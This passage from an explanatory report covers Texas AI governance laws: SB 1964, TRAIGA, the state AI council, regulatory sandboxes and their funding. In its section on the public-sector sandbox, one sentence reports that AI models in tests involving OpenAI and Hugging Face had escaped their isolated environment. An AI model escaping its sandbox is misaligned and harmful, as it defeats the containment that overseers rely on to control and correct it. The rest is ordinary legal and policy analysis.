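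Suppose an agency uses AI to score applications for child care subsidies, and a caseworker makes the final decision. If a low score can turn an approval into a refusal, the system is a controlling factor even though the caseworker decides. The agency or its vendor must then assess the risk of unlawful harm to members of protected groups, the system's limitations, and how the agency manages its data. Under the minimum standards, the agency must also document security risks and performance before launch, and again after any material change to the system, its data or its intended use.

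HB 2060 also separated systems that made final decisions from those that informed an official. SB 1964 refines that distinction by focusing on whether the output can change the result. But its exceptions closely follow Article 6 of the EU's AI Act, covering narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a human has already completed, preparatory tasks, and the detection of patterns in past decisions. The council may have helped persuade Parker that systems capable of affecting decisions needed special rules, but it was not the original source of the exceptions' wording.

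The exception for preparatory tasks could be important because an agency might argue that its subsidy software merely puts applications in order for caseworkers, even though an applicant at the bottom could go without a subsidy if the money runs short. The definition's focus on government services is another weakness. HB 2060 required the council to assess AI's effects on residents' liberty. A tool that identifies a suspect or scores a prisoner for release can deprive someone of their freedom, but it is doubtful that an arrest or a parole decision concerns "access to a government service."

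Outsiders will have trouble checking how agencies handle these cases because impact assessments are confidential and exempt from public records requests. DIR sees them only if it asks. Publishing an honest account of a system's weaknesses could help people attack or manipulate it, but secrecy prevents a rejected applicant from learning whether the agency knew of a problem.

The House committee that Capriglione chaired narrowed the bill. The Senate had passed Parker's version, which required assessments for AI systems generally, but the committee limited them to heightened scrutiny systems. The committee also removed vendors' duty to disclose AI to the public, leaving that duty with agencies.

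Enforcement is stronger against vendors than against agencies. A vendor that violates the law has 30 days to fix the problem after the attorney general notifies it, and another 30 after the agency gives notice that it intends to void the contract. If the vendor still hasn't fixed the problem, the agency can cancel the contract without further obligation. A vendor that loses more than one contract this way may face a ban on state work. Against an agency, the attorney general can seek a court order to stop the violation, but SB 1964 sets no fines.

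### One notice for two laws

SB 1964's disclosure rule conflicts with TRAIGA's in one respect. Under SB 1964, a state agency need not disclose an AI system if a reasonable person would recognize it as AI, but TRAIGA requires disclosure even then. An agency that doesn't disclose an obviously automated chatbot could therefore comply with SB 1964 but violate TRAIGA.

SB 1964 also requires agencies and local governments to post a standardized notice wherever they use an AI system that is public-facing or is a controlling factor in a consequential decision. The notice must describe the system, its data sources, and the measures taken to comply with privacy laws and ethics standards. Public hospitals can instead put a general statement in their patient consent forms.

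DIR published a template called "AI System Facts." DIR's executive director, Tony Sauerhoff, said the template satisfies both laws, according to Industry Insider's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. Agencies do not have to send DIR their completed notices, so these won't produce a central public list of government AI.

### The public-sector sandbox and the new advisory board

The public-sector sandbox lets government bodies test AI with vendors in a controlled setting without fully complying with some regulations. A vendor must describe its system, assess the risks to the public and plan for anything that goes wrong. Participants report to DIR every quarter. HB 2060 gave the council no task of this kind. The sandbox's clearest connection is to TRAIGA, because Capriglione's committee added a requirement that DIR share information between the sandbox and any similar program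 for private testing, such as TRAIGA's regulatory sandbox.

DIR tried the program internally before opening it to others. By August 2026 it was working with six state agencies, all at an early stage. Board members asked about security because AI models in tests involving OpenAI and Hugging Face had recently escaped their isolated environment. Sauerhoff said DIR knew of no AI-related breaches of state systems and could shut down a test environment and then delete its data.

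SB 1964 also created the Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board, which is easily confused with the 2023 council because of its name. Its job is to help agencies adopt AI by sharing information, finding uses that cut paperwork, and recommending the removal of rules that restrict innovation. Unlike the council, the board does not have to examine how government AI affects residents' rights. It also has no seats for experts in ethics, law enforcement or legal rights.

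Governor Abbott named the advisory board's eight members on 6 November 2025. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Eight To Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board* (2025) lists four chief information officers, from the Workforce Commission, the Department of Transportation, the Health and Human Services Commission and the attorney general's office. The other state officials are the prison system's chief financial officer and the head of the Office of Public Insurance Counsel. The two public members work for the technology companies CGI and Snowflake.

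None of the eight had served on the advisory council. Five of the six state officials come from agencies that testified to the council in 2024, but most of these are large agencies that would be natural choices for any such board.

The Legislative Budget Board estimated that SB 1964 would cost about $7.28 million for 2026–27. Texas Policy Research recommended a vote against the bill, judging it harmful to free enterprise and limited government. DIR plans to continue the work. Industry Insider's *DIR LAR Shows Shift From Cybersecurity Expansion to AI* reports that the department requested about $7.1 million for AI in 2028–29. Industry Insider's *DIR Plan Highlights AI, Procurement and Cloud Expansion* describes plans for more guidance, training and sandbox projects through 2031.

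## What are the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council and the regulatory sandbox, and are they working?

TRAIGA created the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council and a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test AI systems while the state waives certain rules. Neither appears to be operating. In August 2026, almost eight months after the law took effect, DIR's executive director, Tony Sauerhoff, told the department's board that council appointments were still pending, Industry Insider reported. The delay also affects the sandbox, which DIR must create in consultation with the council.

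### How the two councils compare

*Texas Artificial Intelligence Council*, a chapter that the Texas Legislature added to the state's Business and Commerce Code through TRAIGA, gives the details of the new council.

| | Advisory council | Texas Artificial Intelligence Council |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | HB 2060 (2023) | HB 149 (2025) |
| Members | One representative, one senator, DIR's executive director or a designee, and four experts | Seven members of the public |
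| Who appoints them | Speaker (the representative), lieutenant governor (the senator), governor (the experts) | Governor (three), lieutenant governor (two), speaker (two) |
| Terms | At the governor's pleasure, for the four experts | Four years, staggered |
| Scope | AI in state agencies | AI in Texas generally, public and private |
| Main duties | Assess the need for a code of ethics; review inventories; recommend steps agencies could take | Advise legislators and agencies; study AI regulation; examine technology companies' influence; train government bodies |
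| Powers | Prescribe the inventory form; report and recommend | Report and recommend; no binding rules |
| Staff | Support from DIR | Support from DIR; may hire an executive director and other staff |
| End date | 1 January 2025 | None |

The new council has a much wider subject than the HB 2060 advisory council had. Its tasks include recommending changes to the Penal Code and product liability law so that AI does not harm public safety or undermine individual freedom. HB 2060 was about government use of AI. When TPPF, a conservative think tank, welcomed the advisory council's appointments, it complained that state agencies had used AI for years to make decisions about taxpayers without transparency.

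But the new council is guaranteed less information. Agencies had to send their inventories to the advisory council, whereas the new council is sure to receive only DIR's reports on the sandbox. The new council must publish a study of how Texas currently regulates AI, but the law sets no deadline, and the council's other reports are optional.

HB 2060 also reserved seats for specialists, including one in ethics. A member of the new council needs expertise in only one of seven fields, which include public policy and government efficiency. The officials who appoint members could therefore fill every seat without choosing an ethics specialist.

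The Texas Artificial Intelligence Council succeeds the advisory council in function only. HB 2060's provisions had expired a year before TRAIGA took effect, and TRAIGA does not revive them, mention the earlier body, or transfer its members, records or unfinished work.

### How the council lost its rulemaking power

The council in HB 1709, which Capriglione filed in December 2024, would have been a stronger body attached to the governor's office. It could have adopted rules, including standards for the ethical development and deployment of AI and guidelines for evaluating a system's safety, privacy and fairness. State agencies could have asked it for written opinions on whether their systems complied with Texas law. Companies would have applied to the council to enter the sandbox.

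It is unclear how far these rules would have bound private companies. The bill allowed only rules necessary to administer the council's duties, which were mostly advisory, although the phrase "development and deployment" seems to extend the council's standards to any developer. The attorney general's power to fine companies came from a different chapter of the bill, so a company that ignored the standards might have faced no penalty.

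The council changed in three stages in 2025:

- **March:** The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, the bill as filed, prohibited the council from making rules and moved it to DIR. Reports to the legislature replaced the written opinions for agencies. The bill also capped the council's costs at 4% of DIR's budget, a limit that is not in the enacted law.
- **April:** In the version the House passed, companies needed DIR's approval to enter the sandbox, according to the Texas Senate Research Center. DIR would also prescribe the application form.
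- **May:** The Senate committee's substitute cut the council from ten members to seven.

The two councils' matching size may mean little, because the new council had seven members only after a Senate committee cut it in May. HB 1709 and the House version of HB 149 provided for eight voting members from the public and two nonvoting legislators. The committee removed the legislators and one of the governor's four appointees. Until then, the proposed council had included a member of each chamber, as the advisory council did, though without a vote.

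No official explanation for removing the rulemaking power was found. The timing suggests that legislators wanted to keep the council from using fairness standards to bring back some of the duties on high-risk systems, which HB 149 also dropped. A reasonable argument for keeping the power is that AI changes much faster than a legislature with long gaps between sessions can respond. The argument against it is that HB 1709 would have let appointees set standards for an entire industry with very little direction from legislators about what "ethical" or "fair" meant.

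The bill as filed prohibited the council from issuing anything that could be "construed as regulations or guidance." TRAIGA as enacted prohibits only binding guidance, so the council can publish voluntary advice. That advice might have some legal effect, because the law gives a company a defense if it discovers a violation by following guidelines from "applicable state agencies." TRAIGA does not specify whether the council counts as one.

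The statement of intent that the Texas Senate Research Center published in May 2025 did not reflect these changes. It still described a council that would "support innovation and oversee compliance," although the council by then had no power to make anyone comply. The enacted law also omits a requirement in earlier versions that companies notify the council when they had corrected a violation.

### Regulatory capture and censorship

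The council has two tasks that are unusual for a state technology body. The first is to evaluate possible "regulatory capture," which normally means an industry controls the rules or officials meant to restrain it. The law's examples are undue influence by technology companies and disproportionate burdens on smaller innovators. The second task is to evaluate technology companies' influence on other companies and determine whether anyone is using AI tools designed to censor competitors or users.

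Both tasks were in HB 1709, but the wording has changed. HB 1709 would have required the council to "investigate and evaluate," while the enacted law, HB 149, requires it only to evaluate. HB 149 also tied both tasks to the use of AI systems. If a large AI developer lobbied for a costly licensing requirement that its smaller rivals couldn't afford, HB 1709 would clearly have covered that attempted capture. Under HB 149, the developer could object that the text refers to burdens "caused by the use of artificial intelligence systems," whereas lobbying caused this one. The council could respond that the phrase doesn't limit the whole task.

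Legislators removed limits on online platforms from HB 149 but kept the council's task of studying censorship. The council can recommend a law on the subject, but it cannot order a platform to restore a post.

Searches found no supporter or critic who discussed these two tasks specifically. The tasks respond to a real problem, because large companies can spread compliance costs over more customers and have more money to spend on influencing rules. A permanent body that looked for such effects could help a legislature that meets so rarely.

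The council is poorly equipped for the job, however. It has only the powers that its chapter of the law grants, and these don't include demanding documents or testimony. A company accused of using AI to suppress a competitor's posts could decline to explain how its system works. The chapter also doesn't prohibit appointing people who work for technology companies, though other state ethics laws may limit conflicts of interest. Some industry experience would help the council understand the systems, but a council made up largely of industry employees would be a poor choice to investigate the industry's influence.

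### One company's route through the sandbox

A hypothetical startup, Llano Appeals, has an AI system that advises homeowners on protesting their property tax valuations and prepares their arguments. Texas requires people who do this work for pay to register as property tax consultants with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. The startup wants to sell its service without registering.

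The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025) sets out what would happen. Llano Appeals would apply to DIR on a form containing:

- a detailed description of the system and its intended use;
- a "benefit assessment" covering possible effects on consumers, privacy and public safety;
- a plan for reducing any harm during the test;
- proof that it complies with any applicable federal AI laws.

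HB 1709 called the second item a "risk assessment." The item still covers the same subjects, but its new name might encourage applicants to put more effort into describing benefits than risks.

DIR would decide which agency normally regulates this kind of business, presumably the licensing department, and Llano Appeals would then need approval from both agencies. The House version required only DIR's approval, and the Senate committee added the other agency's. This is a sensible safeguard, since DIR knows about technology but has no particular expertise in property tax advice. The second approval also gives the licensing department a veto over a company that wants to avoid its requirements.

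If both agreed, the startup could test and sell its service for up to 36 months. During that time, the attorney general and state agencies could not punish it for violating a rule the program had waived. DIR could extend the test for "good cause" without the licensing department's approval, and the law sets no limit on the extension's length.

Llano Appeals would report to DIR every quarter, or twelve times over a full 36-month test. Each report would cover the system's performance, what the company was doing about risks, and feedback from customers and others affected. DIR would have to keep trade secrets and other sensitive information confidential. It would also report to the legislature every year on the number of participants, the results of their tests, and any laws that should change.

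Suppose the system starts inventing comparable house sales, and homeowners lose their protests as a result. The licensing department or the council could recommend removing Llano Appeals from the program on any of three grounds:

- The system poses an undue risk to public safety or welfare.
- It violates federal law.
- It violates a state law that the program has not waived.

DIR would make the decision. The law doesn't require it to follow the recommendation, or set a deadline for responding.

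The program cannot waive TRAIGA's own prohibitions. If Llano Appeals designed its system to discriminate unlawfully against Black homeowners, for example, the attorney general could act against it during the test. HB 149, as filed in March, lacked this limit, perhaps by accident. HB 1709 had protected sandbox participants from penalties "excluding violations" of the prohibited-use rules. HB 149 kept the word "excluding" but omitted the reference to violations, so the sentence made little sense and could have protected participants even from the bans. Later versions restored the limit.

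The law doesn't list the rules that the program can waive or explain how DIR and the licensing agency should choose them. The only rulemaking authority it expressly grants DIR concerns the application form. Llano Appeals would not have to tell homeowners that they were taking part in a test. The law also doesn't expressly prevent homeowners from suing the company over bad advice, although the promise of "legal protection" might lead a company to think it does.

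The sandbox also offers participants less than it would have under HB 1709. That bill would have let them test high-risk systems without facing penalties under its rules on reasonable care and impact assessments. HB 149 removed those duties for everyone, and participants must still obey the bans that remain. The sandbox is now mainly useful to companies like Llano Appeals that face a licensing law or another state rule outside TRAIGA. A company selling ordinary office software might gain almost nothing in return for filing quarterly reports for three years.

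### Where the sandbox idea came from

The idea for the sandbox probably did not come from the advisory council. HB 2060 did not ask the council to design a testing program for private companies, and no document connects the sandbox to its work. The select committee is a more plausible source because it studied private AI and heard from industry. But the official explanation of HB 149 credits the committee's witnesses with identifying problems caused by AI and does not attribute the sandbox to any of them.

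Other governments had already adopted the idea of a regulatory sandbox. A 2024 Utah law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, according to a fiscal note from the Utah Legislature. The law also established a "learning laboratory" where companies could obtain temporary relief from state rules. The European Union's AI Act, also passed in 2024, requires member states to set up AI regulatory sandboxes.

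The clearest sign of Utah's influence in Texas is in HB 3808, Representative Harrison's failed proposal for a second advisory council. It included an "artificial intelligence learning laboratory," the name Utah used (LegiPlex, *Texas House Bill HB3808 Compare Versions*, 2025). TRAIGA instead uses the word "sandbox," and no source for the Texas version was found. Europe is a reasonable guess, since the EU also uses the word and other parts of TRAIGA's early drafts borrowed from the EU's act, but "regulatory sandbox" was a common term long before either law.

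### Waiting for appointments

Searches found no appointments to the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council after Sauerhoff's statement in August 2026, either by the governor, who fills three of the seven seats, or by the lieutenant governor and the speaker, who fill the other four. The Eagle's *Governor Abbott announces latest slate of appointments* (2026) lists the governor's choices for three other bodies on 4 September, but it is weak evidence that the council received no appointments, because it covers a single week and only the governor's choices.

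TRAIGA sets no deadline for the appointments. A deadline might not have helped much, since Abbott missed the one in HB 2060 by almost five months. By the time of Sauerhoff's statement, TRAIGA had been in effect for longer than that, and the appointments were still pending.

Uncertainty about federal law may explain the empty seats. In the Office of the Texas Governor's *Message* on signing TRAIGA, Abbott said he was signing because it was unclear whether Congress would adopt the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That does not show that he is deliberately leaving seats empty. In November 2025, he filled all eight seats on the advisory board created by SB 1964, so he was not avoiding AI appointments altogether.

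The regulatory sandbox has no known participants, and searches found no application form or rules for running it. Industry Insider reported that DIR's board adopted AI rules in February 2026, but those rules concern government systems. The six state agencies working with DIR in August were using the separate public-sector sandbox.

DIR could do some of the preparation without the council. The law makes DIR alone responsible for the application form, and the council has no vote on individual applicants. But DIR must create the program "in consultation with the council," which it can't do while the council has no members. If DIR went ahead anyway, a company relying on the sandbox's legal protection would have to worry about a challenge to the program's validity. The council also can't begin its study of AI regulation without members, so it will probably have little or nothing to offer legislators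 when the next regular session opens in January 2027.

The rest of TRAIGA applies without the council, including the bans on certain uses of AI, the attorney general's enforcement powers and the notice rules for government chatbots.

### The funding clause

Section 9 of TRAIGA excuses state agencies from unfunded duties but lets them use other funds to carry those duties out. The version the House passed did not include this clause. The Legislative Budget Board, which estimates the cost of bills, mentioned the clause in its note on the bill the Senate passed, but not in its description of the Senate committee's version. Senators therefore probably added it between the committee's vote on 21 May 2025 and the full Senate's vote two days later.

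Creating the sandbox is the kind of duty section 9 covers, and it would be fairly expensive. The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) reported that DIR would need eight more employees, at about $1.07 million a year before benefits, and $3 million a year for technology, including $2 million for cloud computing. Each AI system in the sandbox could cost between $50,000 and $400,000. The board assumed that existing resources could cover the council's administrative costs.

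TRAIGA appropriated no money, and it is unclear whether the 2026–27 state budget provided any specifically for the sandbox. DIR requested about $7.1 million for 2028–29 to cover all its AI work, including AI sandbox programs and staff support for advisory bodies, according to Industry Insider. The Legislative Budget Board estimated that DIR's work under TRAIGA alone would cost about $8.1 million over two years, excluding employee benefits. DIR may be planning a smaller program than the board assumed, or it may expect to share staff and computing with the public-sector sandbox. TRAIGA requires DIR to coordinate its AI programs to save resources.

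There is no evidence that section 9 caused the delay. It applies to duties of state agencies, so it wouldn't excuse the speaker or the lieutenant governor from making appointments. Choosing seven people also costs very little. Section 9 could explain why DIR had not built the sandbox, but Sauerhoff's reported remarks were about appointments, not money.

An agency that relies on section 9 must certify that it is doing so in its budget request, so DIR's request could settle the question. Industry Insider's article on the 2028–29 request does not mention a certification, but a short news report could easily have left it out.
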